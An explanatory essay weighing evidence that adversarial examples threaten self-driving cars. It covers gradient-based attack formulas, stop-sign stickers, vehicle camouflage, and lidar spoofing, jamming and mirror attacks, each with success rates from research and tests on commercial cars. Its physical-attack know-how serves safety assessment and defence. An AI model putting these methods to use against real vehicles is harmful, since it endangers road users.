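# Adversarial attacks and the safety evidence for self-driving cars

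## The question, and how a self-driving car perceives and decides

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes on public roads without a person controlling it. It recognises its surroundings using neural networks, which are programs that learn from very many examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2013 researchers showed that a carefully chosen change to an image, sometimes too slight for a person to notice, can make a network misidentify something it had recognised in the original. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. They later made adversarial examples out of real objects, including road signs with stickers on them, which raised the worry that someone could make a car drive through a junction or into a person without touching the car.

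The same worry applies to any robot that is heavy or strong enough to injure people. Self-driving cars are a good case to examine because they are already in use. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026.

### One stop sign, from camera to brake

Engineers have traditionally split driving into steps, each with its own software. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, just over 13 metres per second, towards a junction with a stop sign.

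The car detects the sign through its sensors. Cameras record colour images. Lidar sends out laser light and measures the reflections to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves, but it also measures speed and works in rain and darkness. The newest Waymo cars carry 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Automotive Dive. Waymo (2026) uses the cameras for meaningful details such as road signs and the colour of a traffic light, with lidar and radar as a backup where a camera's view is poor. Lidar can detect a flat plate on a post and measure its distance, but the system depends mainly on the camera to recognise the paint that makes it a stop sign. Lidar and radar can still detect a pedestrian whatever pattern is on their shirt, because a solid body reflects the signals.

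A neural network called an object detector then searches each camera image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. It processes each frame separately and sometimes misses objects. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed an unaltered stop sign from the road. YOLO v2, an older detector, found the sign in every frame within 10 metres, in 71% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31% between 15 and 20, and in none between 20 and 25. Its successor, YOLO v3, found the sign in every frame at 15 to 20 metres.

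A single frame from such a detector is a poor basis for deciding whether to brake, so a tracker links detections from frame to frame into one continuing object. It adds an object only after a detection in H consecutive frames, and drops it only after R consecutive frames without one. Wang and colleagues give H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and H = 3 and R = 5 for another system, Autoware.AI. One setting from the research literature uses R = 40. At 20 frames a second, six frames last 0.3 seconds, in which the car covers four metres. A stop sign that flickers in and out of the detector's output stays on the tracker's list unless the detector misses it for R frames in a row.

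Waymo's system determines the car's exact position by comparing detailed custom maps with live sensor data, Automotive Dive reports. If a map also records a stop sign, the software has evidence of the sign that does not depend on what the camera detects at that moment. Maps do not help with temporary signs or the stop arm on a school bus.

Prediction software estimates where other road users are heading, for instance whether the van on the crossing road will keep coming. Planning software chooses a path and a speed, in this case a stop at the line, and must do so early enough for the car to stop in time. A car travelling at speed v and slowing at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. From 30 mph, that is about 15 metres at 6 m/s², which Wang and colleagues take as maximum braking, and about 26 metres at a gentler 3.4 m/s². A first detection at 10 metres is therefore too late.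 Control software turns the plan into braking and steering commands and corrects them when the measured speed drifts from the planned speed. The cycle repeats as the car slows and the camera's view changes.

Attack research has concentrated on the start of this chain. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences for driving systems. More than 86% dealt with perception, mostly by cameras, and none dealt with prediction or planning. That has begun to change. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) list predicting other vehicles' paths among the tasks at risk.

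### Remote helpers and merged networks

Driverless cars also get help from people in distant offices. Waymo (2024) says its cars can send a question about a confusing scene to a human agent, but the driving software stays in control and does not rely on the answer alone. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, so nobody is watching each car in case it encounters a doctored sign. Tesla's remote staff, by contrast, can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. None of the seven would disclose how often its staff step in. Help of this kind also depends on the software registering uncertainty, so a confidently wrong output triggers no question.

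The human agent can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", the agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

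Self-driving systems are becoming less clearly divided into separate steps. It is no longer true, as Shen and colleagues wrote in 2022, that industry uses separate modules and that end-to-end networks, which go from sensor data to driving decisions in one piece, are only for demonstrations. Waymo (2024) presented EMMA, a research model that turns raw camera images directly into a planned path, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo, Tesla and the startup Wayve now all train their driving networks end to end. Training end to end means that errors in the final driving output lead to adjustments in every part of the network, including the parts that process images.

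A self-driving system can still have separate parts. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast component that combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and a slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, for rare scenes that require general knowledge, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Both feed a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates a path. Separate software on board the car checks that path.

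This makes attacks harder for outsiders to analyze. The frame-counting rules above come from Apollo, Autoware.AI and the research literature. Companies say much less about how long a commercial network retains a stop sign after the camera loses sight of it, or which bad paths the checking layer would reject.

### Who is driving

People often use "self-driving cars" to refer to two different products. They are usually separated using a scale from SAE International, an association of engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls speed. At Level 2 it does both. A human must supervise the whole time at both levels. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is on, and the standard calls it an automated driving system, or ADS. A Level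 3 system may still ask a person to take over. A Level 4 system must reach a safe stop by itself if something goes wrong, but it works only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its maker designed it for. Level 5 has no such limits, and no Level 5 car exists.

Waymo's taxis are Level 4, while Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise, which are available in consumer cars, are Level 2. The level depends on the role the system is designed to give the human, so a person using a Level 2 system is still the driver even if they stop watching the road.

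When a driver assistance system misses a stop sign, the driver may or may not brake. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road safety institute IIHS, warns that supervising is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Crash records for cars with driver assistance (Level 2) therefore measure the machine and the driver together. An empty taxi has nobody to press the brake, though it may have lidar, radar and a layer of checks that a cheaper system lacks. Because of these differences, a successful attack on a driver assistance product is weak evidence about driverless taxis, and a good safety record for driverless taxis doesn't show that driver assistance is safe.

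### What counts as an adversarial example

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines adversarial examples as inputs whose classification an attacker can change at will, often with only a minimal alteration. It traces them back to work on spam filters in 2004, well before the image networks of 2013. The mathematical version, which Yan and Yin set out, starts from an image x that a network f correctly labels y. An adversarial example is a second image x̃ for which

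f(x̃) ≠ y and ‖x̃ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The double bars denote the size of the change, and ε is the most that the attacker may change. With p = ∞, for example, no pixel value may change by more than ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label t, say "speed limit" in place of "stop", needs f(x̃) = t, which is a stricter condition. The search is feasible because attackers can use the same gradient calculation that engineers use to train networks. Engineers use it to adjust a network to reduce its error, and an attacker can use it to find changes to an image that increase the error.

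An adversarial example is an input that someone altered on purpose so that a neural network gives a wrong output. Limiting the size of the alteration suits image files better than roads, because stickers on a stop sign are easy to see, yet any human driver still knows what the sign means. The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the EU's AI Act, sets no size limit in its wording, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which makes it the better test for robots.

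Purpose sets it apart from most of the other ways to miss a stop sign. If low sun or an overgrown branch defeats the detector, that is an ordinary perception error. Ice on the lens is a sensor fault, and the network may be working as well as ever on bad data. Someone who gets into the car's computer and deletes the sign from the tracker's list does act on purpose, but has committed a break-in, and NIST leaves attacks on the computing platform to conventional cybersecurity. The AI Act draws a similar line in a recital available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, between attacks on trained models and attacks on the infrastructure underneath. With a doctored sign, the camera delivers a faithful picture, the computer runs the software that its makers installed, and the answer still comes out wrong. (Stealing the sign would work too, but that fools people just as well.)

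Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses before the Austin incident. This was an ordinary error, dangerous but not caused by an attacker. In December 2025 the company recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles because cars would slow or stop for a bus and then keep going. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) attributes the behavior to a software issue.

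Engineers put harm from faults and circumstances under safety, and harm that someone intends under security. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes much the same division for machine learning, between adversarial and non-adversarial causes of unintended outputs. The division affects what counts as evidence. A safety engineer can estimate how often low sun hides a sign by driving a lot, but can't estimate the risk of an attack that way, because an attacker looks for the conditions that work best. Adversarial examples don't fit neatly into either field, because they are a security problem that can cause a safety failure, such as an injured pedestrian.

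### The argument

The case for treating adversarial examples as a safety concern for robots needs four premises:

1. Crafted inputs can fool the neural networks that robots use.
2. People can make such inputs in the physical world, as objects, markings or signals that reach the network through the robot's own sensors.
3. A fooled network leads to dangerous motion.
4. Such attacks are likely enough, or grave enough, to matter beside the robot's other hazards.

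Premise 1 is about as well supported as any claim in the field. NIST reports that deep networks remain vulnerable even to attackers who can observe only their outputs, and that stronger attacks later defeated many published defences.

Premises 2 and 3 correspond to what Shen and colleagues call semantic gaps. An attacker in the street can place stickers or shine a laser but cannot edit pixels, so an attack that works on image files may be impossible to reproduce physically. A network's error may also never affect how the car drives, because the missed object was still far away or because the tracker kept following it despite the miss. Premise 4 concerns people more than networks. The real-world cases NIST highlights involve face recognition, phishing pages and malware filters, and none involves a vehicle.

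How much the argument must show depends on what "a concern" means. If it means a proven cause of harm, the argument needs cases in which investigators traced an injury to an attack. If it means a credible hazard, which a manufacturer must analyse and answer for even though it has hurt nobody yet, the argument needs good support for the first three premises and some reason to think the fourth is not far-fetched. It can also mean a reason to withhold approval until the manufacturer has solved the problem. This sense is the most demanding, because keeping a car off the road also causes harm if the people who would drive instead crash more often.

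The school bus dispute was about the same distinction. Federal regulators opened an investigation and Waymo issued a recall, so both treated the behaviour as a hazard that needed attention. Authorities in Texas also wanted Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused, arguing that its software fixes were enough.

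## How attacks on neural networks were carried into the physical world

### Why tiny changes add up

An image network turns a long list of pixel values into a few scores, one for each label it knows. An attacker wants to change those scores a lot while changing each pixel very little. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a formula that does this in a single step:

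x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered image. L is the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each pixel, which gives how quickly the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, and ε is the size of the change, the same for every pixel. The formula makes each pixel slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss.

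Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit". A photo of a stop sign scores +0.6. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0001, but together the 10,000 changes lower it by 1, to −0.4, which flips the answer to "speed limit". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.01.

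Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a much larger ε of 0.25, which still left the digits readable, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The formula also worked on deep networks, which are not linear overall. The researchers argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. That explanation is contested, though the attack works either way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight path from an image to its altered version crossed many separate linear pieces, more than paths in random directions did.

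### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the network's internal weights to calculate the gradient directly. Yan and Yin call this a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the network. An attacker without the weights can send the network many inputs and learn from its answers, which may include confidence scores or only labels. The attacker can also design the input on a different network and then use it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. This often works because networks with different designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes on the same altered images.

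An attacker can feasibly send many test inputs to an online image service, and someone who buys a car with driver assistance can at least experiment on it. Testing many inputs on a robotaxi is much harder, since it doesn't report its confidence scores to outsiders. The most informative experiments for robotaxis are therefore those that use transfer or partial knowledge, but most of the famous early experiments used neither.

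### The dispute over stop signs

An altered image placed on the street can fool a self-driving car only if it still works after being printed, lit by daylight and captured by a camera. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, and many of the photos still fooled a classifier. But they took the photos from close up and almost straight on.

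A moving car sees a sign from a continuously changing distance and angle. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this makes adversarial attacks fail. They altered pictures of stop signs to fool a YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. With the attack that worked best at 0.5 metres, the detector found 29% of the altered signs at that distance, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres it found 27% and 28% respectively, so the attack had almost no effect. The researchers then fixed large printed versions to a real stop sign and drove towards them. The detector rarely made a mistake, though it once labelled a sign a sports ball for two frames.

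They concluded that a car could ignore the occasional error by taking a majority vote over recent frames. If nobody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

Their experiments were limited, however, because none of the attack methods had been designed to keep working as the distance changed. Greater distance didn't always help the detector either. With one pattern, made to fool a classifier, detection fell to 70% of the normal rate at 0.5 metres and to 23% at 1.5 metres.

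OpenAI published a reply within about a week. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, agreed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile: enlarging an altered picture of a cat by just 0.2% was enough to restore the right label. But an attacker can include such changes in the search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this expectation over transformation. Their method looks for the x′ that maximises

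E[log P(t | v(x′)) − λ · d(v(x′), v(x))]

where v is a viewing condition drawn at random from a chosen range of distances, angles, lighting and camera noise. v(x′) is what the camera would record under that condition, and P(t | v(x′)) is the probability that the network then gives to the attacker's chosen wrong label t. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets. E means the average over all the viewing conditions. An x′ that works brilliantly from one spot and nowhere else gets a poor average.

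The team 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed this way. In 100 photos from varied viewpoints, a standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82, another wrong object in 16, and a turtle in two. The attack was less reliable on a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled as espresso in 59 photos. In general, making an attack work across a wider range of viewing conditions required a larger change to the object.

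Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked stop signs with a few black and white stickers that look like graffiti. They optimised the sticker pattern over real photos of signs as well as simulated changes. They then filmed a real stop sign, with and without the stickers, from a car moving at up to 20 mph. A classifier labelled the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames with the stickers, and labelled it correctly in every frame without them.

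This result shows that stickers can fool a sign classifier, but it is often wrongly taken to show that they can fool a self-driving car. The researchers had full knowledge of the network, a small classifier they had built to distinguish 17 kinds of sign. They also cropped each frame by hand, so the network never had to find the sign. With rougher, partly random cropping, the classifier answered "speed limit 45" less often, 70% of the time on average, although it gave some wrong answer 90% of the time.

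Lu's group addressed the cropping in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran the sticker team's images and videos through YOLO and another standard detector, Faster R-CNN. Both detected the doctored signs about as well as ordinary ones. A detector has to locate the sign in a whole scene, its boxes never fit exactly, and it can use the surroundings as a clue. These all make an attack harder, and close cropping removes them.

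Two months later, the same group partly answered its own objection in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their patterns fooled Faster R-CNN, but only with drastic changes to the whole face of the sign. On the road, the detector found the most heavily altered sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205 (74%) for an ordinary sign nearby. Two milder patterns worked well in digital tests but mostly failed once printed, and small stickers worked only occasionally.

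Eykholt and colleagues then got better results by adapting their sticker method to YOLO v2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). The detector missed a stickered stop sign in 85% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. To test transfer, they showed Faster R-CNN a poster designed on YOLO v2, and it failed in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. These tests covered distances of up to about nine metres, less than a car needs to stop from 30 mph. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) extended the range to 25 metres, with success rates of up to 92.4% against YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. It included hiding attacks, which stop the system from detecting a real object, and appearing attacks, which make it detect an object that isn't there.

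Lu and colleagues had doubted that a physical pattern could fool a detector across many viewpoints, and they turned out to be wrong. They were right that nearly invisible changes rarely work outdoors and that fooling a classifier is much easier than fooling a detector. Their voting argument has also not been refuted. All of these percentages are model-level success rates, meaning the share of frames in which the network errs, and a car may be able to tolerate errors in many frames.

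### Ways to reach the cameras and the lidar

Printed signs are only one way to deliver an attack. The main alternatives differ mostly in what they demand of the attacker:

| Channel | Knowledge | Equipment | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or poster on a sign | The target network, or a similar one | Printer | One visit to the sign |
| Camouflage on a vehicle | The same, plus the vehicle's exact shape | Large-scale printing | Control of a vehicle that the target will meet |
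| Sticker on the camera | The target network, or a similar one | Small printed sticker | Access to the target car |
| Marking on the road | How the target finds its lane | Paint or a printed surface | One visit to the road |
| Projected light | The target network, or a similar one | Projector | In view of the surface as the car passes |
| Mirror | Where the lidar will be looking | Mirror | Beside or on the road |
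| Laser | The lidar model, often its timing too | Laser and aiming system | In view of the sensor as the car passes |

A sticker on the lens alters every image the camera takes, so the attacker doesn't have to touch any signs. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) demonstrated this with a pattern of dots. It is a strange choice for an attacker who wants to avoid attention, though, since anyone who can reach the camera could also cover it.

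Attacks that use road markings target a different task, finding the lane. Yan and Yin include lane segmentation, in which a network decides which pixels belong to the lane, among the tasks at risk. A marking stays in place and every passing car encounters it, but a camera sees it at a shallow angle and other vehicles can cover it. Projected light leaves nothing for investigators to find. However, it can only add brightness, so it works poorly in sunlight, and the projector has to be running when the car arrives.

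### Camouflage against several cameras

The detectors of 2017 and 2018 processed one image at a time. Many newer systems combine images from cameras all around the car into a single bird's-eye view of the scene and use it to locate objects in three dimensions. A patch on one side of a vehicle is poorly suited to attacking these systems because it covers only part of what the cameras capture.

In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) covered the whole vehicle with a pattern instead. They designed it in a driving simulator, with full knowledge of one network, BEVFormer-base, which builds an overhead map. They optimized the pattern against the part of that map where the vehicle should appear, rather than against the final detection score. Other networks build similar maps, so the researchers expected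 the pattern to work on them too. In simulation, BEVFormer-base's average precision for the car, a detection score with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.618 to 0.191. An existing patch attack, which had not been re-tuned for this test, reduced it only to 0.601.

They then printed the pattern, stuck it on a full-size Audi and recorded it with a six-camera rig, taking 150 samples from different distances and angles. They counted a success when a network detected the car in its normal paint but not in camouflage. The success rate was 49.6% for BEVFormer-base, and 47.0%, 64.4% and 42.1% for three networks not used to design the pattern. The best earlier camouflage, designed for single cameras, reached between 29% and 43% across the four networks.

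This is better evidence for premise 2 than the stop-sign stickers are, because it involves a full-size object, several cameras and successful transfer. But all four models are research models that work from cameras alone, and three of them missed the camouflaged car less than half the time. No driving software acted on their output. The pattern fits only one shape of vehicle, so a different car needs a new design, and a human would easily notice a car covered in it.

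### Adding and removing lidar points

Paint has little effect on lidar, which measures shape. Researchers have built objects whose shape makes them hard for a lidar network to detect, but Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) point out in *You Can't See Me* that such objects must be made with extreme accuracy. Most attacks on lidar instead interfere with the light it uses.

A lidar measures distance by timing an echo. The distance is d = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) explains that a basic receiver cannot distinguish its own echo from any other light that arrives while it is measuring.

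A mirror can fool a lidar without any electronics by reflecting its pulse in another direction. The lidar can then miss the surface in front of it or register an object where there is none. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) presented this as the first passive attack of its kind that could both add and remove objects. A camera may detect nothing where the lidar reports an object, and the car's software must then resolve the conflict.

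Lasers give the attacker more control. The earliest attackers recorded a lidar's pulses and sent them back from somewhere else, and *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) describes how later researchers learned to choose where the fake points appeared. A few fake points aren't necessarily enough to fake a car, because a network still has to recognise an object in them. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) therefore optimised the fake points against the network instead of injecting them blindly, which made lidar injection an adversarial example in the full sense.

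Cao and colleagues removed real objects, such as pedestrians, from lidar data by using two ordinary features of lidar systems: the sensor favours the strongest echo, and the software discards echoes that seem to come from right next to the sensor. A strong fake echo at very short range replaces the real one, and the software then discards the fake. The attacker has to know the lidar but not the neural network. Making the network more robust would not restore the missing points, because it never receives them. In a test with a car at 5 km/h, the attack removed 90% of an object's points with a success rate of 92.7%. Adding cameras helped only partly, as detection rates still fell by 43% to 76% on three research models that combined camera and lidar data.

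Those experiments used an older lidar with a predictable firing pattern. Newer models vary the timing of their pulses at random, and some also give them a "fingerprint", a recognisable spacing that lets the sensor reject foreign light. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars from interfering with each other. They make it much harder to place fake points precisely. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which uses fake points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, requires a known scan pattern and may be less effective against newer sensors for that reason. (A fingerprint is no help against a mirror, which returns the lidar's own pulses.)

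Removing points doesn't require the same precision. An attacker can flood the sensor with pulses at a much higher rate than its own, leaving close to random noise, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026). Fingerprinting had made this attack much less effective. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) got around that defense by using the timing of the target's scan. On three commercial lidars, their version removed more than 96% of the points within a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high.

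The same team also addressed the difficulty of keeping a laser on a small sensor on a fast car. Their automatic aiming system followed a car at 60 km/h from 110 metres. In the earlier physical tests they surveyed, no target had moved faster than 5 km/h and no attacker had been more than 15 metres away. The flooding attack succeeded at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which they took as its braking distance. The version that defeats fingerprinting succeeded every time until the car was 40 metres away. They assumed a straight, flat road and a known sensor height. The equipment is also far more specialised than a printer.

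Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle running the Autoware.ai driving software, which failed to detect a car-sized obstacle ahead and hit it. They ran this removal test separately from the 60 km/h experiment, at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road, to avoid damaging the facilities.

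## When a fooled network changes what the car does

In the lidar experiment by Sato and colleagues, points missing from a sensor's data led to a collision on a real road. Most attack research examines only the network's output. Testing premise 3, that a fooled network leads to dangerous motion, requires letting the rest of the car respond. Closed-loop tests are the most informative. In these tests, as in real driving, the car's movements change what its sensors pick up next. They measure the system-level success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the whole vehicle or product does the wrong thing. This rate can be very different from the model-level rate for the same attack.

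### Hidden signs that still stopped the car

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether the leading attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size doctored signs, placed them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone in nine distance bands, from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They then ran four detectors on the videos to get a detection rate for each band.

They then drove a simulated car towards a simulated stop sign and randomly deleted detections of the sign at the rates they had measured. If a detector had missed the doctored sign in 60% of frames at some distance, the simulated car lost 60% of its detections at that distance. The car had a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and the speed control from OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. It made ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

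None of the attacks caused a violation at any speed where the car responded correctly to an unaltered sign. Yet in tests of YOLO v2 alone, the most successful attack kept the model from detecting the sign in 71.2% of cases, and the other four did so in 5.2% to 53.3%.

The 71.2% figure overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over all nine distance bands, and in the five beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 never found the sign, altered or not. The same calculation for the unaltered sign gives a miss rate of 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, where a car at these speeds has to start braking, YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

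Other attacks did hide the sign, but in the wrong place. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. One attack on YOLO v3 worked well beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. With Apollo's settings, the tracker drops a sign only after six misses in a row. At a miss rate of 9.6%, the chance that any particular six frames are all misses is 0.096⁶, less than one in a million. At a miss rate of 60% it is still only 5%, but at 98% it is 89%. An attack can therefore look impressive frame by frame and do nothing to the car, until it gets close to perfect. (This treats each frame as independent, as the simulation did. In real video, neighbouring frames look alike and misses come in clumps, so long gaps are more likely than these figures suggest.)

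The zero also depended on hard braking. A car at 35 mph needs about 20 metres to stop at 6 m/s² but 36 metres at 3.4 m/s², so a car that brakes gently must have the sign on its list much earlier. When the researchers limited the car to gentle braking, one of the same attacks, on YOLO v5, made it run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's.

### Designing the attack around the braking point

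Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's approach and stopping distance. Earlier attackers had given equal weight to every size at which the sign might appear in the image. But when a car approaches at a steady speed, the sign appears small in the image for most of the way, and once the car is too close to stop, it no longer matters whether the detector finds the sign. The researchers therefore concentrated on the stretch from where the detector first picks up the sign to the last point at which the car can still stop.

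The share of runs in which the car ran the sign rose from zero to around 70% on average:

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The dashes mark speeds that the researchers left out because the car didn't reliably stop even for an unaltered sign. Speed helps the attacker because a faster car must start braking while the sign is still small in the image and easier to hide. At 25 mph, the attack on YOLO v5 needed a further modification to succeed even once in ten runs.

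The redesigned attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in every run at 35 mph with hard braking, even when the tracker was set to keep an object for 40 frames after its last detection. Keeping objects longer does not help if the detector does not detect the sign often enough for the tracker to add it.

The same paper also reports a more worrying result, though less prominently than the stop-sign results. The researchers tested a shirt pattern from earlier work that hides its wearer from a detector. The original pattern led the simulated car to hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. A redesigned version raised this to 82%. So at least one attack from before 2023 can succeed at system level, even though the stop-sign attacks failed.

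All of this happened in simulation, with cameras as the only sensors and an attacker who had full knowledge of the detector. Wang and colleagues say the effect on a real vehicle remains unclear.

### Four cars that anyone can buy

Mostly the same researchers next tested commercial products. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, they borrowed or rented four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. Each had a camera system that shows the driver speed limits, stop signs or both. The manufacturers keep these systems secret, so the researchers used transfer attacks, which they designed on two public networks and then tried on the cars. They chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in the physical world.

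Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, including one that recognised both. These five pairings of car and sign, with three attacks and two public networks, gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each doctored sign three times on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

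The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for the same attacks in the papers that introduced them.

Both successful attacks involved stop signs and the same car. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit recognition. One of the two successful attacks had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so this car was more vulnerable to it than research models had been. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, had also fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it worked on none of these four. Published transfer rates were therefore a poor guide to which attacks would work on these cars. The average across the four cars also understates how vulnerable the one car was.

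The researchers estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands. (They named five models to disguise which four they had tested.)

Three repeats are also few, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one test out of eight. A person drove every car, so the tests measured what appeared on a screen and involved no automatic braking. They are evidence about driver assistance, and only indirectly about driverless cars. The signs stood on a rooftop where no map would have recorded them, so maps can't explain the failures.

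The rooftop's speed limit was 5 mph, which probably helped the cars. The runs began roughly 50 metres from the sign, a distance a car covers in 22 seconds at 5 mph but in about three seconds at 35 mph. A slower car gets many more chances to detect the sign, and one detection can be enough if the car retains it.

### Why hiding is harder than appearing

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how long the cars kept a detection. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After waiting up to a minute, they drove past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars retained the detection every time. A tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it, but these cars kept the detection until they had passed the sign's location, however long that took. The researchers call this spatial memorization.

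Sign memory has opposite effects on hiding and appearing attacks. Suppose a car has m separate moments at which it could detect a sign and store it, and that an attack succeeds at moment i with probability fᵢ. A hiding attack has to succeed at every moment, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. If the moments are independent:

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

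With ten moments and the same success rate at each, the results are:

| Success at each moment | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost never | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost always |
| 99% | 90% | almost always |

If a car responds to a sign it detects at any one of ten independent moments during its approach, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in only about a third of approaches (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign just 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in about two thirds, because it has to work only once.

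By the same arithmetic, the low speed could have mattered a lot. If hiding had to succeed at one moment each second, with a 90% chance each time, it would work about 10% of the time over the 22 seconds that a car takes at 5 mph, and 73% of the time over the three seconds it takes at 35 mph.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to detection rates they had measured outdoors. With full knowledge of the network, the three hiding attacks had average model-level success rates of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5%. Allowing for sign memory reduced these to 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. They also compared the hiding and appearing attacks from one earlier paper, *Seeing isn't Believing*. At model level, the hiding attack was about three times as successful as the appearing attack. With sign memory, the appearing attack succeeded more often, at 87.6% against 45.1%, and at 64.2% against 12.4% when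 the attacks were transferred to other networks.

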